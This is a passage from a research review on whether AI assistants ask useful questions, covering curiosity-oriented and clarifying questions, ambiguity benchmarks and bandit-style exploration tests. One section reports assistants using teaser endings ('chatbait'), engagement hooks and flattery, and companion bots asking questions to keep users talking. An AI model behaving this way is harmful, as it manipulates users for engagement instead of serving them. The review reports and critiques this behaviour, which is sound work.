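| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 22.0% | 28.8% |
| OASST1 | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 23.7% | 28.1% |

Well over a third of the real questions in WildChat are curiosity-oriented, so "rare" is too strong a word for that collection. Among individual models, GPT-4 had the highest share of curiosity questions, at 54% of its curiosity and non-curiosity questions combined, and Llama 2 7B had the lowest, at 20%. This isn't a fair ranking, because the models talked to different people about different things. It is safer to conclude that most questions in every collection had some other purpose, and that reflective, perspective-taking and counterfactual questions were much less common than the other three curiosity-oriented types.

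These figures describe the mix of questions, not how often a model asks them. A model that asked one reflective question in a thousand replies, and no other questions, would score 100%. The models named in the data, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, came out in 2023, so the mix may be quite different in current assistants.

### What users do next

Borah and colleagues also looked at whether curiosity-oriented questions make users more inquisitive. They matched each one with a question of another kind, asked by a similar model on a similar subject, choosing the one whose earlier conversation was most similar. A judge model then labeled whether the user's next message expressed curiosity. In the three collections with real models, it labeled messages as curious more often after curiosity-oriented questions, by 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points. In OASST1 the difference was only 1.5 points.

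The users' next messages were also 3 to 11 words longer in those three collections and contained more words associated with reasoning, such as "why" and "I wonder". Some of the increase is probably due to users answering the assistant's question, since "Why did this happen?" calls for a longer reply than "Bullets or a table?" Users didn't consistently ask more questions of their own. The share of next messages with a question rose by 2 percentage points in WildChat but fell by 3.5 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

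The matched pairs also differed in other ways. In WildChat, the replies containing curiosity-oriented questions were still 0.8 standard deviations longer after matching, and the users who received them had already been using more reasoning words. The researchers correct for these differences in their word-based results but not in the judge's figures, which rely on matching alone. The increase in reasoning words was largest among users who were already writing inquisitively. The questions may strengthen an existing interest, or interested users may write messages that lead a model to ask such questions.

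A separate analysis followed users over five messages and found that they were slightly *less* likely to express curiosity in the first three messages after a curiosity-oriented question than after another kind. The groups were about level at the fourth message (+0.1 points), and the curiosity group was 1.4 points ahead at the fifth. Borah and colleagues suggest that users' curiosity may emerge gradually, but a gradual effect can't explain why one analysis finds a clear increase in the very next message and the other finds a decrease.

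The two analyses used different samples, judge models and definitions of user curiosity, any of which could explain the conflict. The longer analysis also seems to include only conversations that lasted for all five messages, which would leave out anyone who quit because the question put them off. Its sample is small, with 1,861 messages in total, or about 370 at each step. If those were split evenly between the two groups and about half expressed curiosity, the 95% interval for the difference between groups would extend roughly 10 points either way. All the reported intervals include zero, so neither the early dip nor the late rise is good evidence of a real difference. The immediate increase is better supported, though it is only a correlation.

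### Whether people want the question

For a more direct test, the researchers showed 50 people in the US a series of user messages, each with three possible replies. They report judgments on 230 items, but these seem to be individual judgments, because the later analysis covers only 93 distinct items. In one message, a user was thinking about changing careers but worried about regretting it. The direct answer advised comparing finances, interests, skills and opportunities. The non-curiosity question was "Would you like me to give a straightforward answer?" The curiosity-oriented question asked which parts of the current job would be hardest to give up and what the user hoped a new career would make possible.

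People most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. But they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them "more curious or more likely to continue".

That wording combines being curious with continuing the conversation, but someone who asks for advice and gets only a question has to continue, curious or not, because they still don't have the advice. The design also makes people choose between an answer and a question, though an assistant could give a short answer and then ask a question. The direct answer always came first and the curiosity-oriented question last, so the order may also have affected people's choices. In the career example, the non-curiosity question is so empty that preferring the curiosity-oriented one to it proves little.

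Borah and colleagues then counted a question as useful if it made the participant curious, seemed acceptable to ask and didn't feel burdensome or unsafe. By consensus, 18 of the 93 items were useful, 39 were not, and 36 were unclear. Eighteen is low, given that the researchers had deliberately looked for messages where a question might help. Participants were most receptive when the user faced a dilemma or was framing creative or research work, and less so when the user wanted an explanation. They liked reflective and exploratory questions best and causal ones least.

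GPT-5 mini, a newer model, seems less selective. In a pilot on 80 such messages, 7.5% of its replies contained a question when the prompt called for direct answers. When the prompt told it to ask questions if needed, 96% of replies contained a question, and just over half contained a curiosity-oriented one. Participants didn't rate these questions, so the comparison is loose, but the words "if needed" evidently did very little to limit how often the model asked.

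### Closing offers and teasers

People who want to know something often ask just a very short question, while assistants tend to answer at length and end with a question. *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* (Jung, Mun and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with Reddit users replying to the same 3,564 posts on r/NoStupidQuestions, a forum for everyday questions. The study sorted the questions in these replies by social action, such as requesting information, seeking confirmation, making an offer or challenging a claim.

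GPT-4o and OLMo 2, an open model, asked far fewer questions than people did. The other four models relied heavily on rhetorical questions and requests for information. None of the models asked many challenging questions. When one post asked why some people eat straight from the container, a Reddit user replied by asking why anyone bothers to move food to a plate. GPT-4o, prompted to ask questions if necessary, listed five reasons, then asked "Do any of these reasons resonate with what you've observed" and invited more context.

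Jung and colleagues found that the models' requests for information often followed templates of this kind, including "Would you like to know more about…?" That question is an offer, so the total for information requests probably overstates how much information the models sought. Prompting the models to ask questions if necessary pushed information requests as much as 85 percentage points above the human level. After further training, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 requested less information and confirmation than their base versions, while Llama 4 requested more.

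Reddit is an imperfect standard for an assistant. A commenter can reply with only "why?" because somebody else will answer the original question, but an assistant is the only one replying.

Users of commercial assistants have also complained about closing offers. In a September 2025 *Atlantic* article quoted in NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers*, Lila Shroff described asking for headache tips and getting "prodding follow-up questions" at the end. By March 2026, some users were seeing teasers. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces a ChatGPT reply about a haircut that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without saying what it was. Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The notes give no indication of how common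 such endings were before or after the change.

The haircut teaser has no question mark, so a count of questions would miss it. It also reverses the usual direction of curiosity by opening, in Loewenstein's terms, a gap in the user's knowledge rather than the assistant's. The assistant could have closed that gap in the same sentence, and it gains no information from the teaser.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on newer models, though it doesn't isolate closing offers. It tested 26 models, including several from September 2026, against nine rules for social behavior. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Grok 4.7 did best, breaking the rules in 13.8% of checks overall. Hooks were not among the three most common failures, the third of which was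 flattery, at 54%. These percentages are not rates for everyday use, because the paper selected checks that at least one of three older models had already failed.

Some engagement-seeking questions would be hard to identify by type. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, users described follow-up questions at the end of every turn. The study also quotes a companion that, after a user said he felt better, asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief". Out of context, this could pass for a reflective question. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) describes a customer service bot instructed to answer the user, write a smooth transition and then ask a question that the operator wants answered. The user's answer provides real information, but giving it may not help the user. A judge would need to see the operator's instructions as well as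 the conversation to classify such a question properly.

An assistant can also sound attentive without asking much. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) found that acknowledgments and restatements made up 34.1% of an AI interviewer's turns, while questions that pressed for more depth made up 4.9%. When the bot asked questions, it put two or more in one turn 28.7% of the time, against its instructions, and people often answered only the first. Counting each of those questions separately would make the bot seem more inquisitive even though it was collecting less information.

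### Does clarifying count as curiosity?

Borah and colleagues' scheme classifies a clarifying question such as "Oregon or Maine?" as a non-curiosity question. Much of the other research on whether models ask questions, including the tests with ambiguous requests, tests mainly for clarifying questions. Even the earlier study by Borah, Jin and Mihalcea gave credit for any genuine question.

The psychology partly supports both positions. An assistant choosing between two Portlands faces the kind of uncertainty that made Berlyne's readers curious, but its question serves a task, so it doesn't count as curiosity under the strict definition that Kidd and Hayden describe. The curiosity-oriented group doesn't fit that definition well either. "What assumptions are you making?" is largely meant to reveal a gap in the *user's* thinking, and the assistant may not need the answer.

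The disagreement is therefore mostly about whose lack of information matters. The share of curiosity-oriented questions measures how far an assistant's questions prompt the user to think further, which a tutor or adviser might want, while the rate of clarifying questions measures whether the assistant gets what it needs to do the job. An assistant that asked "Oregon or Maine?" whenever it should, and nothing else, would score zero on the first measure. One that asked "What does punctuality mean to your team?" and assumed Oregon would score 100% on that measure, even though it might get the time wrong.

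Health advice shows why the second measure should be scored separately. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary assistant with one designed to ask for context. Users of the context-seeking assistant were much more likely to reply with details such as "I have painful itching" when it asked about a rash. Borah and colleagues would probably classify that question as a context request, but the answer could completely change the advice.

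Under a third definition, curiosity is the ability to think of good questions. In *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a2+b2=c2?*, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave models 1,988 statements, some deliberately false, and told them to write the questions a curious person might ask on first seeing each one. Phi-2, a small model, did as well as or better than much larger ones. Because the models were told to write questions, this test can't show whether a model would ask one unprompted or notice that it needed the answer.

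Context requests and clarification repairs are the most relevant types for judging whether an assistant gets missing information, and closing formulas should not count. The instructions for labeling conversations in *CoWriter* (2026) already exclude "How does that sound?" when an assistant merely adds it to finished work. An evaluator could also record whether the assistant's next reply used a fact from the user's answer. That would help classify "Why are you moving it?", whose purpose isn't clear from its wording alone.

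## Testing whether a model asks when a request is ambiguous

To test whether an assistant asks clarifying questions when it should, an evaluator needs ambiguous requests that call for a question and clear requests that don't. The best clear requests are copies of the ambiguous ones with the missing detail added, which keeps the topic and tone the same. For example, "What time should I give the Portland office?" becomes "What time should I give the office in Portland, Maine?" If the model asks for clarification on the first version and answers the second, it is almost certainly responding to the missing detail.

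The evaluator sends each request in a new conversation and leaves the model free to ask questions. The prompt should not mention asking questions, because GPT-5 mini went from rarely asking to almost always asking when Borah and colleagues changed the instructions.

A person or a judge model then labels each reply as an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. A reply needs two labels if the assistant gives a time and then asks which Portland the user meant. Replies such as "9:00 in Oregon, noon in Maine" should get their own label, because they give the user the right time without a question. The main result is the *ask rate*, the share of requests on which the model asks a clarifying question, reported separately for ambiguous and clear requests.

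This invented example uses 100 ambiguous requests and 100 clear ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ambiguous requests on which the model asked for clarification and the share of clear requests on which it didn't.

| Model | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests | Share of its questions that were needed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 83% | 52% |
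| B | 60 | 50 | 55% | 55% |
| C | 55 | 5 | 92% | 75% |

Only C distinguishes ambiguous requests from clear ones well. A test with only ambiguous requests would rank B first, although a lead of five in a hundred could easily be luck. Measuring only how many of the model's questions were needed would make A look nearly as good as C, even though A missed 95 of the 100 ambiguous requests. A model that always asks, never asks or asks at random has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%, so A and B are both close to useless for detecting ambiguity.

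Whether A or B is worse depends on how common ambiguous requests are. With the scoring from the first Portland example (1 for a right answer, 0.7 on average for a guess, 0.1 off for each question), C scores 180.5 on these 200 requests, half of which are ambiguous. B, which asks often, scores 177, and A, which rarely asks, scores 170.9. If only 100 requests in 1,000 were ambiguous, C would score 976.5, A 970.1 and B 937, because B would ask many more unnecessary questions.

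### Ten models and a thousand search questions

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) ran this kind of test on ten models, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. Min and colleagues built AmbigQA in 2020 from questions people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every answer a question could have and, when they found several, wrote a more specific version of the question for each answer. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

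The researchers used the questions in three ways. They had each model answer them and scored the answers. They then had each model judge whether each question was ambiguous. Finally, they had a judge model, GPT-5 nano, go through the replies from the first task and mark whether each one contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. They did all this with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. These are the results without passages, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published figures:

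| Model | Asks: ambiguous | Asks: clear | Judges ambiguous questions correctly | Judges clear questions correctly | Balanced accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 75.5% | 48.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2% | 0.0% | 65.2% | 39.5% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
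| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.2% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3% | 0.2% | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.9% | 5.4% | 68.7% | 38.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.9% | 2.8% | 69.7% | 31.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 36.7% | 52.4% |

Most models rarely asked for clarification. Seven of the ten answered ambiguous questions more than 95% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, so its extra questions weren't a response to ambiguity.

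The judge model's labels aren't fully consistent. For GPT-4.1 on clear questions, it found an answer in 99.5% of replies and no refusals or clarifying questions, yet it marked only 93.4% as pure answers. Under the judge's instructions, those two figures should be equal. The errors are larger than most of the ask rates, so differences of a few tenths of a point aren't meaningful. The overall finding that ask rates are low is more reliable. At least 80.9% of every model's replies to ambiguous questions counted as pure answers, so even if all the remaining replies had contained a question, no ask rate would have exceeded 19.1%.

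Adding passages made the models ask even fewer questions. Su and Cardie describe this effect as consistent, but for most of the models it amounts to a handful of replies. The drop is clearest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku. Sonnet's ask rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Haiku went from asking about 28 questions to 14 on the ambiguous set, and from about 23 to 2 on the clear set, where asking was unnecessary. A larger share of Haiku's remaining questions were therefore useful.

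An instruction to answer directly may have lowered these ask rates. According to the paper, each model was "asked to answer it directly", which might describe such an instruction or might only mean that the researchers sent the question alone. The paper includes the prompts for the other tasks but not this one. It is also unclear which models were tested, because one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models where the text lists Claude 3.5.

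A second study makes it unlikely that an instruction explains the result. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, sent six models the bare text of 1,832 AmbigQA questions. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of them. The six were Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller open models from the OLMo and Qwen3 families, all with extended reasoning switched off. None of the models in either study came out in 2026, so an evaluator would need to repeat the test before assuming that a current assistant behaves the same way. (Work on newer models often measures something else. *ClarEval* (2026), for instance, scores how well coding agents' questions cover the missing requirements.)

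A model that answers without asking can still state which reading it assumed. When Baan and colleagues read the replies of two small models to 33 ambiguous questions, about half of the replies did so at least partly. "It's 9:00 in Portland, Oregon" is still a guess, but a user in touch with the Maine office would notice the mistake, which they couldn't do if the reply were only "9:00".

### Do the models know that a question is ambiguous?

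Eight of the ten models labeled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but the models very rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity but don't show it. They attribute this to training that rewards answers that look helpful.

The same models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o correctly labeled 80% of the ambiguous questions but also gave that label to 62% of the clear ones. Su and Cardie note this bias, and balanced accuracy shows how much it weakens the claim that the models "know" when a question is ambiguous. With this many questions, the sampling error on balanced accuracy is about 3 points either way, so the scores of Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo can't be distinguished from chance. The best two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, reach about 62%, which is modestly above chance.

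If GPT-4o asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would ask 725 times in this sample, including 263 times when the question was already clear. It would behave much more like Model B than Model C. Training a model to act on its judgments would therefore take it from asking too rarely to asking too often, unless the training also improved those judgments.

The judgment prompt may make the model more likely to call a question ambiguous. It lists signs of ambiguity, including that a question "lacks sufficient context" or could refer to different times, and includes an instruction to list the interpretations if there are several. Almost any short question can be read as fitting that description. GPT-4o also called 65% of the more specific versions ambiguous, although the annotators had written them to have a single answer.

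Some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably faults in the labels, though. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) checked AmbigQA questions by hand and found some that only look ambiguous. One is a request for the latest version of the iPhone software. The annotators had listed different answers for different years, but "latest" has one answer on any given day. Another is about when and where the Winter Olympics began, and a correct answer gives both facts. A model that correctly calls these questions clear is marked wrong under AmbigQA's labels.

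The annotators also disagreed with one another. Baan and colleagues dropped 170 of the 2,002 questions in AmbigQA's development set because one annotator had treated them as ambiguous and another hadn't. That is 8.5% of the set, but many questions had only one annotator, so there was no one to disagree. The set has 3,312 annotations in total, so at most 1,310 questions can have had more than one, and annotators conflicted on at least 13% of those. No model could score close to 100% against such labels, and the better models' true scores may be somewhat higher than 62%.

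Retrieved passages help models distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones more than Su and Cardie suggest. With passages, balanced accuracy improved for nine of the ten models, from an average of 56% to 60%. Su and Cardie stress that passages made some models less likely to recognize ambiguous questions. GPT-4o's score on those questions fell from 80.3% to 62.4%, but its score on clear questions rose from 38.1% to 64.2%.

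The evidence still supports a weaker version of "knowing but not showing". The better models can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones to some extent, but their ordinary replies show almost no sign of this. GPT-4 doesn't fit this pattern, because it judged 85% of the ambiguous questions to be clear, and answering them was consistent with that judgment.

Models and people also notice different kinds of ambiguity. Su and Cardie sorted the explanations by type of ambiguity, and nearly all the models cited a shared name more often than people did. People more often cited scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. Portland is a shared name, so an evaluator who tested only cases like it might overrate a model that would never ask how broad an answer the user wanted.

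### Choosing the right question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether a model asks about the right thing, using problems that the model can solve once it learns a single missing fact. The paper calls only these problems "underspecified", to distinguish them from problems with several possible meanings.

In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many she has now. The answer is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is how many she had and x₁ is how many she ate. The problem gives x₁ = 1 but not x₀. The model can choose to ask for x₀, ask for x₁, or say that no question is needed, and the correct choice is to ask for x₀. The difficult versions work the same way with more steps. In the logic problems, a long list of rules describes Alice, and the model must find the one property that would settle whether, say, she is pleasant. In the planning problems,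 it must find the one fact about a partly hidden arrangement of blocks that determines the shortest way to rearrange them.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Arithmetic in words | Arithmetic as equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% | 96.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% | 94.7% |

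The arithmetic problems have only three or four variables on average, while the logic and planning problems have about 38 and 46, so part of the gap comes from having more variables to consider. But a standard search procedure that works through the possibilities ten steps deep finds the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

Li and colleagues tested whether choosing a question is harder than solving the problem. They had each model solve the problems with the missing fact restored, then checked which questions it had chosen for the ones it solved. On planning problems, GPT-4o solved at least one complete version of 2,275 out of 7,500, but it chose the right question for only 33% of those 2,275. This is good evidence that its difficulty choosing questions is separate from any difficulty solving the problems.

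The logic result gives only limited support to the researchers' conclusion that strong reasoning may not be enough to find the missing fact. GPT-4o's score on the logic problems stayed at 27.4% after filtering, but the filter removed nothing, because GPT-4o passed it on all 1,150 problems. The filter was easy to pass, since the complete problems have true-or-false answers and a model had to get only one complete version right. Even Gemma 2 2B, a very small model that almost never chose the right question, passed on 1,101.

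QuestBench gives the model a list of possible questions. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, made models write their own. They took trivia problems that require combining several facts and deleted one fact. In one problem, the task is to say when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. The remaining text names the composer as Terry Riley, and his date of birth is gone. The model writes a question, a second model replies with a fact from a list, and a third tries to solve the problem with that fact added. The score is the share of the lost performance that the reply wins back:

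recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score without it) / (score with all the facts − score without the deleted one)

If the third model scores 40 without the fact, 60 with it and 50 after the reply, recovery is 50%. GPT-4o's questions recovered 41.7%. A baseline that repeated the original task as its question recovered 22.5%, apparently because the answering model tends to choose facts that share words with the question. On a smaller set, GPT-4o's questions recovered 48% as much as a person's, though that person was one of the researchers and knew how the test worked.

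Toles and colleagues' test and QuestBench, like Javaji and Zhu's test, don't measure whether a model decides to ask a question. Toles and colleagues always have the model write one, and QuestBench gives it a list of questions to choose from.

### When the missing details take several turns

In many conversations, the user leaves out more than one relevant detail. Someone who writes "I'd like to feel more connected to people" might be a new arrival in a city or a manager who works from home, and good advice would depend on their budget, schedule and much else. *InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 such scenarios, built from 500 opening messages. Each message could plausibly come from either of two people, and each person has a goal, an obstacle and five constraints that the message doesn't mention.

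A *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user, talks with the assistant for up to ten turns and reveals at most one piece of information per message. After each of the assistant's replies, a judge model uses a checklist of five yes-or-no items to assess whether the assistant has found out what matters. The assistant earns credit as it completes the checklist.

De Oliveira and colleagues tested eight mid-sized models. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku and, close behind it, the small open model Falcon3 7B. Llama 3.1 8B came last. No model's average score came near the maximum, even after ten turns. The paper shows the scores only in charts. In the best quarter of each model's conversations, the stronger models most often needed six messages. The ideal was five, with one well-aimed question per item. The most common failure was replying to the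 vague opening message with a long list of general tips.

InfoQuest's scores reflect both the assistant's questions and the simulator's help. The simulator has access to the list of open checklist items and starts to drop hints after two unproductive turns, so a model that only offers tips can gain credit by waiting. All the opening messages are vague, so InfoQuest can't detect a model that also questions users whose requests are clear. The researchers hadn't yet compared the judge's decisions with people's. InfoQuest is best suited to comparing how quickly models collect details from a user who reveals them slowly. Anyone who wants an ask rate would have to count the questions in the conversation logs and add a set of clear opening messages.

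### Ambiguous for a person, ambiguous for a model

A model can only weigh the readings it knows about, but all these tests treat ambiguity as a property of the request. Tang and colleagues call the number of correct answers to a question its *world ambiguity*, and the number of those answers that a particular model can give its *model ambiguity*. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has at least two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has a model ambiguity of one, so the question isn't ambiguous to it.

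They conclude from this that a model should say so when it knows none of the correct answers, answer when it knows one, and ask for clarification when it knows two or more. To estimate how many it knows, they prompt the model six times to list all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a version of the question that leads only to that answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" It then answers the new version ten times. If it gives the same answer at least six times, that answer counts as known.

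On 100 questions with corrected labels, the method recovered GPT-5.4 mini's known answers better than having the model list them once. It scored 74 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missing and spurious answers, compared with 59 for the single list. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the method had no real advantage over a single list and did worse than an earlier method that the researchers had tuned on the same data. A strong model may not need an elaborate procedure to notice that a question has several answers.

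The rule seems wrong for a model that can answer one reading of a question and recognizes another that it can't answer. Suppose a model has information that there was a 1967 film but not about who voiced the snake in it. Its model ambiguity is one, so the rule has it answer "Scarlett Johansson". If the user meant the older film, the model could have foreseen that mistake. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model recognizes but can't answer. An assistant with a search tool could also look up the older film after the user confirmed they meant that one, so the rule shouldn't depend on how many answers such an assistant has memorized.

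A model can also mistake its own lack of knowledge for ambiguity in the request. Baan and colleagues tried to make models ask more sensibly by showing them their own uncertainty. The model answers a question ten times, then reads its answers and decides whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. If some answers begin "In the US" and others "In Canada", asking which country the user means is usually reasonable. But the answers also vary when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In one case, a model had named several actors for the same part, so it invented film adaptations to explain the differences and treated the question as ambiguous between them. A user asked to choose between these adaptations would have no way to answer.

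Their figures make it possible to work out how selectively the models asked. About 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous. When a prompt offered Gemini 2.5 Flash the choice of answering, asking or declining, without showing it any sampled answers, 76.7% of the questions it asked about were ambiguous. The ratio of its two ask rates is therefore

(0.767 / 0.233) / (0.585 / 0.415) ≈ 2.3,

so it asked about ambiguous questions 2.3 times as often as about clear ones. The same ratio is 11 for Model C and 1.2 for Model B. OLMo2 7B scored 0.8, which means that it asked less often when the question was ambiguous. Showing Gemini its ten answers lowered its ratio to about 1.3.

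Seeing samples that showed its own uncertainty made Gemini worse at asking when a request was ambiguous, which is the usual standard. It became slightly better at asking when it would otherwise be wrong. Answering unaided, Gemini was right on 37.5% of the questions it would ask about under the plain prompt and 33.5% of those it would ask about after seeing its samples. The samples therefore shifted its clarifying questions towards cases where it was likely to be wrong, whether or not the user had been unclear. In many of those cases, it should have searched or admitted it didn't know instead of asking the user.

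Asking is also pointless if the model can't use the reply. Baan and colleagues gave each model the annotators' more specific version of every ambiguous question, which is about what the model would learn from a perfect question and reply. Gemini's accuracy over the whole set rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3 8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. On the ambiguous questions alone, the gains are about 16 points and 1 point. With the 0.1 penalty from the Portland example, asking about every ambiguous question would be worthwhile for Gemini but not for Qwen3 8B, which mostly lacked the facts to answer under any reading.

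Of the ten models in Su and Cardie's study, the small ones may have failed to ask for clarification in large part because they could produce only one answer to each question. Qwen2.5 7B answered every specific version of the question correctly for just 3.3% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 did so for 21.4%, or about 123 questions. Different versions usually have different answers, so it must have been able to produce two or more answers to nearly all of these. Yet it asked for clarification on only about two of the 575 ambiguous questions. Even if both were among the 123, it asked about fewer than 2% of them.

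Before penalizing a model for not asking a clarifying question, an evaluator can give it each clear version of the request in a separate conversation and see which ones it can answer. If it can answer two or more, it has a real choice to make, so the evaluator should measure how often it asks on those requests. The evaluator should score the remaining ambiguous requests separately, on whether the model says which reading it assumed, looks up what it lacks, or admits that it doesn't know.

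## Testing whether a model explores uncertain options

Asking a question only helps if somebody knows the answer. If an assistant has to find out which of two subject lines gets more replies to an email, nobody can tell it, so it has to send some emails with each. *Exploration* means choosing an option partly to learn from its outcome, not only for its expected reward.

Researchers usually test exploration with a *multi-armed bandit*, a game named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The player repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option gives random rewards around its own average, which the player doesn't know, and the player sees only the reward from the option it chose.

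Suppose a player has tried option A ten times, with an average payoff of 0.6, and option B twice, with an average of 0.5. A *greedy* player always takes the best average so far and stays with A. UCB1, a standard rule for playing bandits, adds a bonus to each average, and the bonus is larger for options with fewer tries:

score = average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tries, n is the number of tries of that option, and ln is the natural logarithm. After 12 tries, the scores are

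A: 0.6 + √(2 × 2.485 / 10) ≈ 1.30

B: 0.5 + √(2 × 2.485 / 2) ≈ 2.08

so UCB1 picks B. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the rule would pick it six times in a row before returning to A. Judging by the averages so far, each of those tries costs 0.1. But two tries reveal little about B, and its true average might be 0.8.

*Regret* is the total amount a player loses, on average, by not choosing the best option every time. If B's true average is 0.8 and A's is 0.6, a player who stays with A loses 0.2 per round, or 20 over a hundred rounds. The greedy player settles too early and never discovers this loss, because it never sees the rewards B would have given. With only one round left, though, taking A would be right, because the player couldn't use anything it learned about B. As with the Portland question, the value of information depends on how much it can improve later decisions.

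### Settling too early

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on games of this kind. The harder game had five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In five of ten runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the 100-round game. A greedy player failed this way in 48% of runs and a UCB rule in 2%. With some other prompts, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally until the end.

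Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt hinted at exploring, summarized each button's average so far, and told it to reason step by step. These models are now old, but the study also shows that measuring only rewards can hide a failure to explore. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4's median reward over 100 rounds was higher than the UCB rule's, because the runs that happened to settle on the best button did very well.

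*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found the same habit in Gemma 2, a family of small and mid-sized open models. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the larger versions tried 6.5 buttons on average and rarely tried a new one after the tenth round. Without written reasoning, every version tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

The researchers also told the largest version to calculate the UCB scores before choosing. It correctly identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). The models in Su and Cardie's study also failed to act on their judgments about ambiguity, but many of those judgments were wrong, whereas this model's calculations were usually right.

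Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller versions with reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earned a high reward more likely. When the reward was the game's payoff, the share of buttons tried by the smallest version rose 12 percentage points. Adding one point to the training reward for each new button tried raised the share from 50% to 70%. The biggest improvement came from having the model try every button at the start, which brought the largest version close to the UCB rule's performance. It mostly chose well once it had a result for every button, so its main weakness was collecting information.

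Trying only a few options can work well. With 20 buttons and 50 rounds, the larger Gemma models had lower regret than the UCB rule, which spent much of the game trying every button. The researchers rightly attribute this to the short game.

### When an option's name suggests its value

UCB1 takes no notice of what the options are called, but a language model reads their names. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave models three options that paid 75, 50 and 25. The names were either random strings or "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and in some games the researchers swapped "Highest" and "Lowest". The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst):

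| Player | Random names | "Highest" is the best option | "Highest" is the worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The payoffs in these games didn't vary, so one try of each option would have shown which was best. With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB1. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the worst option. When the task was recommending clothes, OLMo's regret reached 1.00.

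The models explored much more when the researchers made every payoff negative by subtracting 100. This doesn't change the problem, because the gaps between options are the same. Austin and colleagues think models have learned what rewards normally look like, so they treat a payoff of 25 as acceptable and one of −75 as bad.

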